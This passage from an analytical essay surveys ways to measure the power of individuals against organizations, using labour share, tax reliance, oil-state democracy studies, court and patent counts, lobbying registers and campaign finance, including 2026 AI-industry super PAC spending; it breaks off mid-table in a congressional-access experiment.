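The closest published measure of how much organizations depend on labour is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The gap between 60 and 54 is partly due to that series leaving out government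 and farms, but the series itself has fallen by several points since 2000.

The International Labour Organization estimated that labour's share of global income was a little over 52 percent in 2024, about 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. The decline began well before companies had AI capable of replacing workers.

How much of the decline in the labour share is real depends on how statisticians count income from self-employment. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. Suppose an economy pays 55 in wages, 30 in profits and rents, and 15 to the self-employed. The labour share is 55 percent if none of the self-employment income counts as labour income, 70 percent if all of it does, and about 65 percent if it is split in the same ratio as wages to profits and rents. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor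 Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, attributes about a third of the published US decline to the way statisticians handled this income.

Software and research raise a similar problem. National accountants used to treat a company's research spending as a running cost. They now treat it as investment, which adds to measured output and counts the addition as capital income. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products* (2020) that this change explains the whole long-run decline in the US labour share. I don't think the dispute is settled, but anyone who interprets a small drop in the labour share as lost power should check that the drop remains after both corrections.

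Even if measured perfectly, the labour share would be an imperfect measure of dependence, because it shows what organizations pay for work, not how easily they could replace it. A company that could switch to AI next month may still be paying full wages today. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. In that projection, wages would look reassuring until quite late. Strikes are more revealing because they show what an employer loses when people stop working, but they are rare and workers choose when to hold them.

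### Taxes, soldiers and officials

States need people's money as well as their work. In fiscal year 2025, individual income taxes brought in about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate income taxes a little under a tenth. Some of the individual income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits. If we assume, for illustration, that 70 percent of the individual income tax falls on pay, taxes on work supply a little over two thirds of federal revenue. In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions together make up close to half of all tax revenue.

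Those figures leave out the sales taxes people pay from their wages, which also make the state dependent on workers. They also make the resulting leverage look more widely shared than it is. The top 1 percent of US taxpayers paid about 40 percent of federal income tax in 2022, so the government has more reason to worry about losing a few rich residents than many poor ones.

The need for soldiers has already fallen far. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, roughly 9 percent of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 percent. Americans did not lose the vote as a result, which counts against any simple rule that rights disappear once a state needs fewer soldiers. But the state still needed their taxes, and even a small army is made up of people who can refuse an order.

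Because people can refuse orders, headcounts are a poor guide to how much a government depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers come from the population, so if a government harms it too much, they may stop obeying or let others overthrow the government. A more useful measure would be how many people have to cooperate for the government to carry out a given order, such as clearing a square of protesters. If autonomous machines cut that number from 2,000 to 20, the army might still employ almost as many people as before.

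Government employs roughly 18 percent of workers in the average OECD country, and many civilian officials use discretion when they apply the rules. An employment count would show AI's effect only if AI led to job cuts. It would not show the change in an office that kept all its staff but had them approve whatever the software recommended.

### An AI share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues propose recording an "AI share of GDP" separately from labour and capital. At present, the accounts count what a company earns by using AI as profit, alongside the earnings from its trucks and buildings, so nobody can see how much of the fall in labour's share is due to AI.

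It is hard to decide what AI's work is worth. Suppose an insurer pays claims clerks $1 million a year, then switches to an AI system that does the same job for $50,000. AI's contribution is $50,000 if measured by what the insurer pays for it, or $1 million if measured by the wages it replaced. If the insurer keeps the savings, the other $950,000 becomes part of its profits, and statisticians have to decide whether to credit that to AI. If competition forces the insurer to cut premiums instead, that money is no longer counted in its contribution to GDP.

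If AI became cheap, its share measured by spending could stay small even if it did most of the work. Measuring the share by replaced wages would avoid this problem, but it requires estimating what people would have charged, often for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Neither version measures who gains control. AI earnings could go to millions of small business owners or to three companies, with very different effects on individuals' share of power. The statistic would be a useful warning that organizations' interest in labour is falling, and it would help separate AI from the other causes of a falling labour share, but it can't replace figures on ownership. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, which comes closer to measuring control and is probably easier to define, at least for companies with good payment records.

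### What oil states show about dependence and political voice

These measures matter for steering power only if being needed gives people a say. The usual test is oil-funded states, which political scientists call rentier states. They get much of their revenue from selling a resource, so they need less from their citizens. If a state's dependence on its citizens gives them a political voice, oil money should weaken that voice.

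In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences. He found tentative support for three explanations. The first, and the only one directly about dependence on taxpayers, is that governments with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces the pressure for representation. The second is that they can pay for larger security forces. The third is that oil wealth may not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them politically assertive.

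Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Their main objection was that oil states differ from other states in lasting ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938, so comparing it with Sweden shows little about how oil affected it. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on resources. They found no such pattern, and some of their results linked greater reliance on resources to more democracy.

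Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that long-run data obscure a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Andersen and Ross found that oil held back democracy only after governments nationalized the industry or demanded far more of the proceeds. This fits the dependence argument well, since oil frees a ruler from relying on taxpayers only once the ruler gets the money. But it also leaves only a few decades of evidence, much of it from one region.

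In *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that reliance on natural resources makes autocracies less likely to become democracies but has no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survive. Norway is a familiar example of a democracy that has survived such reliance. This suggests that when a state depends less on its people, the change does more to stop them from gaining a political voice than to take away one they already have.

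That is somewhat reassuring for democracies that expect to rely on AI revenue, but the analogy with oil is loose. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, while AI could reduce the need for both staff and taxpayers. No democracy in the data has experienced both changes at once. On the other hand, an oil exporter sells mostly to foreigners, while an AI company may earn much of its money from customers at home, who need income to buy its products.

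Governments that live on oil revenue often own the oil, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government that relied on taxing AI profits would depend on those companies. Emerson's principle implies that the companies would gain the leverage that workers lost. Countries without large AI companies might lose wage taxes and get little in return, which would make their governments poorer without making them more independent.

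Paying citizens a share of the proceeds would protect their incomes but not necessarily their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live mainly on state payments and contribute little in taxes, the state gains economic leverage over them. In Coleman's terms, such payments increase people's interest in something the state controls. A legal claim that the government couldn't withdraw would instead give people control of the resource.

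## Counts of people and organizations in courts, patents and public life

Eight years before he published his exchange model in full, Coleman tried a much simpler way to measure the rise of organizations, which was to count how often they appear in public records and news. *The Asymmetric Society* (1982) presents counts of the parties in cases before New York State's highest court, from the 1850s to the early 1970s, and of the people and organizations on the front page of the *New York Times* from the 1870s onward. In both, organizations' share rose and individuals' share fell. The title refers to the asymmetry between a person and an organization that deal with each other, in which the organization usually has more money, knows more and sets most of the terms.

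Few other sources go back so far. Nobody ran opinion surveys in the 1850s, but courts already wrote down who sued whom.

Counts of appearances are a poor measure of power, though. A company that loses all its cases is counted as often as one that wins the same number, and a company strong enough to keep its disputes private isn't counted at all. Appeals cost money, so parties who can afford them are overrepresented in a state's highest court. Front-page counts have the same attribution problem as the Nvidia case. When a president signs a treaty, one coder will record a person and another will record a state.

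### Who sues whom in federal court

Galanter's *Planet of the APs* (2006), where "AP" stands for "artificial person", applied the idea to US federal courts. He first presented the work as a lecture, and SUNY Buffalo Law School's *Planet of the APs* (2005) reports its main figures. He said the share of federal civil cases in which an individual sued an organization rose from about 40 percent in 1970 to 60 percent by the time of the lecture.

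*Exploring Economic and Democratic Theories of Civil Litigation* (Hadfield, 2005) gives a fuller version of the same count, with the share at 41.3 percent in 1970 and 60.5 percent in 2000. Galanter's second figure is therefore probably for 2000.

Hadfield used a database of closed federal civil cases. It usually lists people by surname only, so she treated one-word names as individuals and longer names as organizations, then checked samples against the courts' own records. Her method wrongly counted cities such as Hartford as individuals, along with many officials who were in court only because of their office. She could correct the totals for 2000, but for 1970 she had to assume that each kind of case had the same error rate as in 2000, so the 1970 figures are less certain.

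| Who sued whom | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual against individual | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| Individual against organization | 41.3% | 60.5% |
| Organization against individual | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Organization against organization | 26.1% | 22.3% |

Over thirty years, individuals rose from 57 to 70 percent of plaintiffs and fell from 33 to 17 percent of defendants. Their share of both sides combined barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, so a plain count of appearances like Coleman's, which doesn't separate plaintiffs from defendants, would have missed both shifts.

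It is unclear whether that move reflects a change in power. Galanter observed that a growing share of everyone's dealings is with organizations, as when a supermarket replaces a family grocery. That alone could produce the rise. Suppose people have 1,000 dealings a year with one another and 1,000 with organizations, and one dealing in a hundred ends in a lawsuit. Half of their suits are then against organizations. If dealings with organizations grow to 3,000, that share rises to 75 percent, even though people are no better at holding organizations to account.

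But people also gained rights they could sue over. Hadfield attributes much of the growth in civil rights cases to new statutes and wider remedies. Cases under ERISA, a 1974 law that protects workplace pensions and benefits, rose from 700 in 1980 to 7,700 in 1990. An employee who can sue a pension fund has more power over it than one who can't, so part of the increase probably reflects individuals gaining power.

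Case outcomes would help separate the two explanations. Hadfield cites a study by Theodore Eisenberg and Henry Farber in which companies won 91 percent of their cases against individuals, while individuals won 50 percent of theirs against companies. She also reports win rates from *Corporations in Court* (Dunworth and Rogers 1996) for about 2,000 of the largest US companies between 1971 and 1991. These companies won 71 percent of the time as plaintiffs and 61 percent as defendants. Parties that weren't businesses won 64 percent of the time as plaintiffs and 28 percent as defendants.

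These large gaps don't directly measure unfairness. A company may sue only when it has an unpaid bill and a signed contract, while an individual may go to court with a weaker case because the grievance matters to them. The figures also cover only cases that ended in a judgment, which leaves out settlements and many dismissals.

Filing a suit doesn't guarantee a public hearing. In *The Vanishing Trial*, Galanter (2005) told a US Senate committee that the share of federal civil cases reaching trial had fallen from 11 percent in 1962 to 1.8 percent in 2002. Hadfield found that judges were more likely to decide cases without a trial when individuals had brought them, and that organizations were more likely to settle theirs.

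The biggest limitation of the 60 percent figure is that it covers too little of the legal system to represent the whole. Hadfield left out prisoners' petitions, which were 22 percent of all federal civil cases in 2000 and would have added to the suits against organizations. She also left out the government's suits to recover student loans, which would have added to the suits against individuals. About 98 percent of US litigation takes place in state courts, where the typical case can be very different. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that debt collection suits in state courts had grown from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, or roughly a quarter of civil cases. In most of these suits, a company sues a person, who often loses by failing to respond.

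Extending the federal series past 2000 would require careful data cleaning. In fiscal year 2020, new federal civil cases rose by more than half, partly because many veterans and service members filed claims over earplugs made by 3M. A simple count would show a historic surge in individuals suing organizations, even though much of it came from the earplug claims.

### How lawyers divide their time

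Organizations buy most legal work, at least in Chicago, even though individuals bring most federal suits. In *The Changing Character of Lawyers' Work*, Heinz, Laumann and colleagues compared interviews with random samples of 777 Chicago lawyers in 1975 and 788 in 1995. In both surveys, 82 percent of the lawyers approached took part. The lawyers estimated how much of their working time they spent on each field of law. Fields that mainly serve companies and other large organizations rose from 53 to 64 percent of that time, while fields that mainly serve individuals and small businesses fell from 40 to 29 percent.

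Individuals got more legal help in total, because the number of lawyers in Chicago roughly doubled. If the city's lawyers supplied 100 units of work in 1975 and 200 in 1995, the individual and small-business fields grew from 40 units to 58, while the corporate fields grew from 53 to 128. Individuals therefore fell further behind the organizations they might face in court, which probably matters more in a contest between two sides than the increase in their own legal help.

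The categories are rough. Heinz and colleagues put criminal prosecution, city government and work for labor unions in the corporate group, and the other group includes small firms. Chicago also has more corporate headquarters than most places. Still, the survey measures the resources each side has for legal fights, which counts of cases don't. Galanter compared the result to a basketball game between two equally talented teams, one with six-foot players and the other with seven-foot players. The shorter team sometimes wins, but over many games the height difference shows up in the scores.

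### Companies in free-speech cases

A court that strikes down a law changes the rules for everyone, so constitutional cases reflect power over society's direction more closely than suits over pensions or unpaid bills do. *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment* (Coates, 2015) examined 423 US Supreme Court decisions since 1946 on freedom of speech, the press and assembly. It divided them at *Virginia Pharmacy*, the 1976 decision that struck down a ban on advertising drug prices and so extended free-speech protection to ordinary advertising.

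| | Before the 1976 decision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Cases a year involving a business | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Cases a year involving an individual | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Businesses' win rate | 20% | 55% |
| Individuals' win rate | 41% | 55% |

Coates concludes that companies have "begun to displace individuals" as the direct beneficiaries of free-speech rights. The table shows only that companies took a much larger share of the victories, not that individuals won fewer. Multiplying cases by win rates gives businesses about 0.3 wins a year before 1976 and 1.2 after, while individuals' wins rose from about 1.8 to 2.0. Coates's summary also puts the share of free-speech challenges that now benefit companies and trade groups at nearly half, higher than the 35 to 40 percent of Supreme Court cases that have involved a business since the late 1980s.

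The kind of company that challenged laws on free speech grounds changed more clearly than the number of such companies. Before 1976, every business that overturned a law on these grounds was in the business of expression, such as a newspaper or a film distributor. Later challengers included drug sellers, funeral homes and an insurance claims manager, who objected to rules on advertising or disclosure. Federal appeals court decisions citing the main test for commercial speech rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14.

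Coates acknowledges that the Supreme Court picks its cases, so its docket is a poor sample of all disputes. He also had a side in the argument. He sat on the legal advisory committee of Free Speech For People, which campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, and the paper grew out of the group's symposium, according to its *New York Times Article Shines Light On New Scholarship* (2015).

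The party that wins a case may not be the one that benefits most, either. Consumers who wanted to compare drug prices brought *Virginia Pharmacy*, and companies have relied on it ever since. Conversely, a newspaper won *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case that Coates codes as a business case, but the ruling also protects any citizen who criticizes an official.

### Who owns new inventions

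Individuals' share has fallen more steeply in US patents than in any of the other counts. The government classifies each patent by who owns it on the day it is granted. Individuals owned about four fifths of new patents at the start of the twentieth century, about half in the early 1930s, about a fifth in 1970 and well under a tenth by 2015.

Every US patent names at least one human inventor, but most inventors now work for organizations and sign over their inventions as a condition of employment. In 1900, many inventors worked alone and sold their patents to companies after the grant, so the early figures overstate how many inventions individuals kept.

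The transfer still matters because a patent's owner decides whether to use the invention, license it or leave it unused. Inventors who sell a patent can at least refuse the sale, but employees who signed away their rights on their first day no longer can. Patent shares therefore measure a loss of control more directly than court counts do, but only for one kind of property. They weight trivial and vital patents equally, and they leave out the huge quantities of free software, writing and video that individuals produce without seeking patents.

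### The argument that organizations are only instruments

These counts are alarming only if organizations gain at people's expense. The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen questioned whether they do in a reply to Galanter, *In (Faint) Praise of the Large APs* (Dan-Cohen, 2006). In his view, a company is a tool, so resenting its wealth is like resenting a car's large engine, and what matters is who owns the company.

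A rich person's victory in a lawsuit against a poor one has an obvious effect on inequality, but the effect of a victory by the telephone company AT&T depends on who ends up with the money. It may go to a few wealthy shareholders or to millions of people with pensions, and employees and customers may get some of it. Dan-Cohen stresses that these gains are hard to trace and that a company's success doesn't imply any particular distribution of them.

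He adds that unions, nonprofits and government agencies also have permanent legal staff and long experience of the courts, and can use both against companies on behalf of people who have neither. The law can also treat a company more strictly than a person. Sacrificing a person's rights for the general good fails to respect that person, but a company has no claim to such respect, so legislators can regulate it whenever the public interest requires.

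Dan-Cohen's last argument concerns fairness outside the courts. Large organizations have adopted rules and procedures much like a legal system's. An insurance officer who reviews a claim applies written policies and isn't spending her own money, so she has no personal reason to refuse it. Many more people can use such procedures than could afford a lawsuit, though he concedes that the quality of the justice they get is more doubtful.

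These are good reasons not to read the counts as a measure of harm. They give weaker support to the claim that individuals have power over society's direction, because most of them concern who benefits from organizations rather than who controls them. Unions and agencies do give people some influence, but when unions restrain companies, organizations are still settling matters with each other. How much power a union's members have depends on what happens inside the union.

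Berk (2006), in *Corporate Power and Its Discontents*, raises a related objection to Galanter, that the opponents of big companies have seldom been lone individuals. American unions in the late nineteenth century were also creations of law, and the American Federation of Labor welcomed rulings that treated companies as natural entities, hoping that courts would extend the same status to unions. If Berk is right, a count that only separates individuals from organizations hides much of the contest. Counting companies, unions, nonprofits and state bodies separately would fix that with little extra work.

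The instrument view is weakest for organizations that act without their members' agreement. Coates describes IMS Health, a data company that sued to overturn a Vermont privacy law restricting the use of doctors' prescribing records, and won in the Supreme Court in 2011. The company had more than 7,000 employees and more than 3,000 registered shareholders, and its directors and officers together owned less than 3 percent of the shares. Coates argues that a few managers decided to sue, with almost no one else involved, and that most owners and employees living in Vermont had more to gain from the law than from the lawsuit.

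However, somebody chose to sue. The case is consistent with managers using a company for their own purposes, with other people's money. Coleman's book has a section on how power gradually shifts to those who have the right to use an organization's resources, and this looks like an example.

An organization can also reach a decision that none of its members wants. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a company's policy is to close a factory if demand is falling, costs can't come down and the workers can move to other sites. Three directors vote on each condition separately.

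| | Demand is falling | Costs can't come down | Workers can move | Would close the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the policy |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the factory closes, even though every director thinks it should stay open. Real boards can usually reopen a question when the answer seems absurd, so this is probably rare at the top of a company. It is easier to imagine in a large bureaucracy, where a different office settles each condition and nobody is responsible for the overall decision.

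Organizations are therefore instruments of their members to varying degrees, and the quantity $q$ from the example of an AI agent casting an investor's vote can measure the degree. Here $q$ would be the probability that the organization takes an action when its members want it, minus the probability that it does so when they don't. A small club might score close to 1. IMS Health's shareholders would probably score close to 0 on the Vermont lawsuit, since nobody asked them, while its senior managers would score much higher. None of the historical counts contains the information needed to calculate $q$.

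Dan-Cohen qualified his argument at the end, saying that the benefits of organizations depend on politics and that companies' political influence may block the reforms that would make their dominance acceptable.

### Counting AI agents as a third kind of actor

Courts, patent offices and company registers sort everyone into natural and artificial persons, and AI agents are neither. Local News Matters explains that only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, and describes AI systems as a possible new type of artificial person that may not serve human interests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* distinguishes people, members of the human species, from persons, whatever the law recognizes as such. A count of legal persons would therefore include no AI agents until a legislature created a category for them, and could then immediately include thousands even if the software was doing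 nothing new.

An analyst counting AI agents by what they do must first decide what counts as one agent. Suppose 50 people and 10 companies have disputes with one another, and one AI model runs as 5,000 separate agents on their behalf. AI makes up less than 2 percent of the actors if the model counts once, and 99 percent if every running copy counts. Counting decisions instead of agents avoids this problem, because the number of copies doesn't affect the total.

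The records would also need a second entry for each event, showing who or what made the choice. If a landlord's software files for eviction whenever rent is five days late, the court lists the landlord as plaintiff, just as it would if the landlord had spent a month deciding. An affordable approach, suggested by Hadfield's method, would be to draw a random sample of cases and ask the parties whether AI had drafted the papers, selected the cases or decided to file. Some would refuse to answer, since lawyers keep such discussions confidential.

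Patents would be harder to use as a measure. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a human being, so applicants have to name a person however much of the work AI did. As long as that rule lasts, every listed inventor will be human. Surveys of lawyers' time would also become misleading. If a company's software drafts in a minute what used to take a lawyer a day, the company will seem to be using less legal help when it may be using more.

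Coleman's front-page count would be the easiest to extend to AI agents, because a newspaper can report what an AI agent did whether or not the law recognizes it. Coders could add AI as a third category now and apply it to old issues too. They would have to separate stories about what an AI did from stories about the companies that sell it, and allow for editors losing interest in what has become routine.

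## Lobbying and campaign money

Organizations also try to change laws by hiring lobbyists and funding election campaigns. Lobbying and donation registers measure resources, as share registers do, but they cover money spent specifically to influence public decisions.

### What lobbying registers record

Lobbying firms in the United States file a quarterly report for each client. Each report lists the firm's lobbyists, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress they approached, and the fee (Washington Examiner, *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, 2026). Companies with their own lobbyists file similar reports, which include what they pay outside firms, so adding up all the reports would count some money twice.

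Bloomberg Government put federal lobbying spending in 2025 at about $5.3 billion. Another count based on the federal filings gives $5.08 billion from 15,768 organizations, an inflation-adjusted increase of 11 percent from 2024.

Most lobbying money comes from business. The political scientist Lee Drutman, who wrote *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015), calculated that businesses spent $34 on lobbying for every $1 spent by unions and public interest groups, according to Good Authority's *What we get wrong about lobbying and corruption*. HuffPost's *America's Lobbying System is Broken* puts business spending in 2012 at $2.57 billion, more than three quarters of all lobbying spending. At that ratio, unions and public interest groups spent about $76 million, or roughly 2 percent of the total. The remaining fifth or so came from others, such as universities and city governments.

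The 2025 figures are sorted by industry, which makes it hard to update Drutman's ratio. Health care spent $868 million, and finance, insurance and real estate spent $711 million. If unions and public interest groups still had their 2012 share of spending, they spent a little over $110 million.

Individuals barely appear in lobbying registers. A rich person can hire a lobbyist, but someone who writes to a senator doesn't have to register. Because almost everyone in the registers represents an organization, the data can be used to compare businesses with unions, but not organizations with individuals.

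Disclosed lobbying totals also leave out much of what organizations do to influence policy. The legal definition of lobbying excludes testifying at public hearings, filing comments on draft rules and mobilizing citizens to contact Congress, as Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) note in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Chicago Booth's *How Lobbying Led to Crony Capitalism* describes a $50 million advocacy budget at the biotechnology company Genentech, of which only $5 million went to traditional lobbying and the rest didn't have to be disclosed. This suggests that the national total is far too low, though one company's budget can't show by how much.

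The European Union's Transparency Register covers more activities, including campaigns aimed at the public. But companies report their spending in broad bands, and groups that don't represent commercial interests report their whole budget instead of their lobbying costs. Nobody can use these figures to calculate a reliable EU total or a split like Drutman's. Researchers have made estimates for single industries. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign for lobbying reform, put the technology industry's spending at €151 million a year in 2025.

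The EU records lobbyists' access better than the US does, because European commissioners, their advisers and senior officials have to publish their meetings with lobbyists and members of the US Congress don't. Transparency International examined 4,318 of these meetings from December 2014 to June 2015 and found that about 75 percent were with business lobbyists and 18 percent with nongovernmental organizations. These figures are old, but the analysis is easy to repeat, and in 2025 the Commission extended the publication rule to more of its managers. Meetings are arguably a better measure than money, because officials have limited time to divide among groups.

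### Who pays for election campaigns

US law limits a person's gifts to a federal candidate to a few thousand dollars per election, and bars companies and unions from giving candidates anything from their own funds. But since 2010, people, companies and unions have been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that spend on elections independently of the candidates. The Federal Election Commission publishes the names of people who give a committee more than $200. Smaller gifts appear only as a lump sum, and some nonprofits spend on elections without naming their donors.

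In 2024, small donations supplied roughly 40 percent of the money Kamala Harris's presidential campaign raised and 30 percent of Donald Trump's. These percentages exclude super PACs, where the largest donors put most of their money. The advocacy group Americans for Tax Fairness estimated that 100 billionaire families gave $2.6 billion in that year's federal elections, about a sixth of all the money spent. Elon Musk alone gave about $290 million.

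Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races in 2026, more than the $3.33 billion the candidates raised, according to federal filings cited in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The 25 largest individual donors gave the outside groups at least $1.03 billion. Small donors would have had to supply 31 percent of the candidates' money to match that amount.

Organizations' share is harder to calculate, because a committee's donors can include other committees, nonprofits and companies whose backers stay hidden. In *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, Brunet (2026) compared the top 40 donors in midterm elections since the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed unlimited outside spending by companies and unions. Brunet found that labor unions had disappeared from the list, cryptocurrency interests had surged, and the money had become harder to trace.

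A billionaire's gift to a super PAC can be counted as individual or organizational power. The donor is an individual spending personal money, but the committee that decides how to use it is an organization, and the donor may be giving to protect a company. Suppose a committee raises $60 million from company founders, $30 million from their companies and $10 million from small donors. If the analyst classifies the money by who gave it, individuals have a 70 percent share, or 10 percent if the founders are acting for their companies. If the analyst classifies it by who decides how to spend it, individuals have no share.

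### Political spending by AI companies

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about 2 percent of the outside spending in Semblen's count. The larger super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded an investment firm together, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Donation records list all four as individuals, though it would be misleading to describe the network as a citizens' movement.

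The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. A count of election donations would therefore include Amodei's gift but miss Anthropic's larger one.

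Campaign spending can be as hard to trace as donations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this arrangement broke disclosure rules.

AI companies also pay for ordinary lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose by nearly 70 percent to almost $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). Seven large technology companies spent a combined $50 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Minkin's *Major tech companies have spent a combined $50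 million on lobbying* (2025). These figures exclude the Brockmans' personal gifts, so an analyst who used only the lobbying register would miss much of the political money connected with OpenAI.

The two networks got poor election results for the money they spent. More than $21 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future more than $8 million opposing him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not clearly defeat the policy. In South Carolina, the network's committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October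 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway. A high success rate in those races would not be evidence of power over the results. It may have spent the money to gain the winners' goodwill rather than to change the results.

### Why organized interests have an advantage

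*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation for the dominance of business lobbies. Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little, even if the large group has more to lose in total.

Suppose a trade rule costs 100 million households $10 a year each and gives ten companies $100 million each. If $1 million of lobbying by one company raises the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, that company's expected gain is $5 million, so it would pay for all of the lobbying alone if it had to. A household that could lower the chance by 5 points would save an expected 50 cents. It would save the same amount if other households fought the rule instead, so each has a reason to free ride. The ten companies also have a reason to free ride, but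 each would notice if another stopped paying.

Large groups can get around the problem by offering members-only benefits, such as insurance or legal help. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that Olson's theory also underrates large groups in another respect. Retirees, patients and consumers have often won representation because the public and officials see their claims as more legitimate than an industry's. Companies seem to agree, since they recruit such groups as partners. When US telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone service, they paid for the whole campaign but brought in dozens of citizen groups. One coalition member told Baumgartner and colleagues that they had to "put a human face on this".

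The 2026 votes on data centers fit Trumbull's view better than Olson's, because residents organized and won against companies that each had far more at stake than any one resident. But a town is small, and a proposed data center is hard to ignore. A rule that costs everyone $10 a year gives people much less reason to organize.

### What the money buys

Olson's theory predicts who will lobby, but not whether the side with the most money will win. Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether it does. They took a random sample of federal lobbying reports, weighted toward the most active organizations, and asked a lobbyist at each selected organization to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to social workers' fees in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 sides (sets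 of participants who wanted the same result), and followed each issue for about four years.

The richer side won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource compared. For individual organizations, no correlation between resources and success reached 0.10. Businesses did slightly better than other organizations, as did organizations that employed former officials. According to the publisher's summary at Chicago Reference, 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

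One reason is that rich and poor organizations often work together. Drug companies and AIDS activists, usually opponents, jointly lobbied for money to supply medicines to people without adequate insurance. Since everyone on a side gets the same result, a success for the companies counted equally as a success for the activists. About 40 percent of the advocates in the study were government officials. Sides with allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, did better, but lobbyists with a powerful ally often faced opponents who had one too.

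Opposing efforts can also cancel out. Suppose a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing if both sides lobby or neither does, 80 percent if only supporters lobby, and 20 percent if only opponents do. Each side's lobbying then changes the chance of passage by 30 percentage points, which is a large M in Dahl's terms. A researcher who studied only bills on which both sides lobbied equally hard would see about half of them pass and might conclude that lobbying has no effect.

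Defending the existing policy was one of the strongest predictors of a side's success, which favours anyone who has won before. If an industry got a tax break twenty years ago, it wins again every year that Congress leaves the tax code alone, but the advantage from its earlier spending doesn't show up as a return on this year's spending. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses this to reconcile the study with statistical research that finds interest groups influential. A few entrenched groups at the top tend to get their way, while total spending on the two sides of an issue roughly balances.

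The sample also contains only issues that some organization was already lobbying on. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the study's finding that the problems of poor people were missing from the congressional agenda. If money helps decide which issues reach the agenda, comparing winners and losers across the 98 issues will not detect that influence.

### Access and influence in experiments

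Experiments can show what would have happened otherwise, at least for one kind of contact. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organization that was asking members of Congress to support a ban on a chemical. In summer 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings with about a dozen of the group's members in each district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It called them donors in the emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices and constituents in the other emails.

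| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

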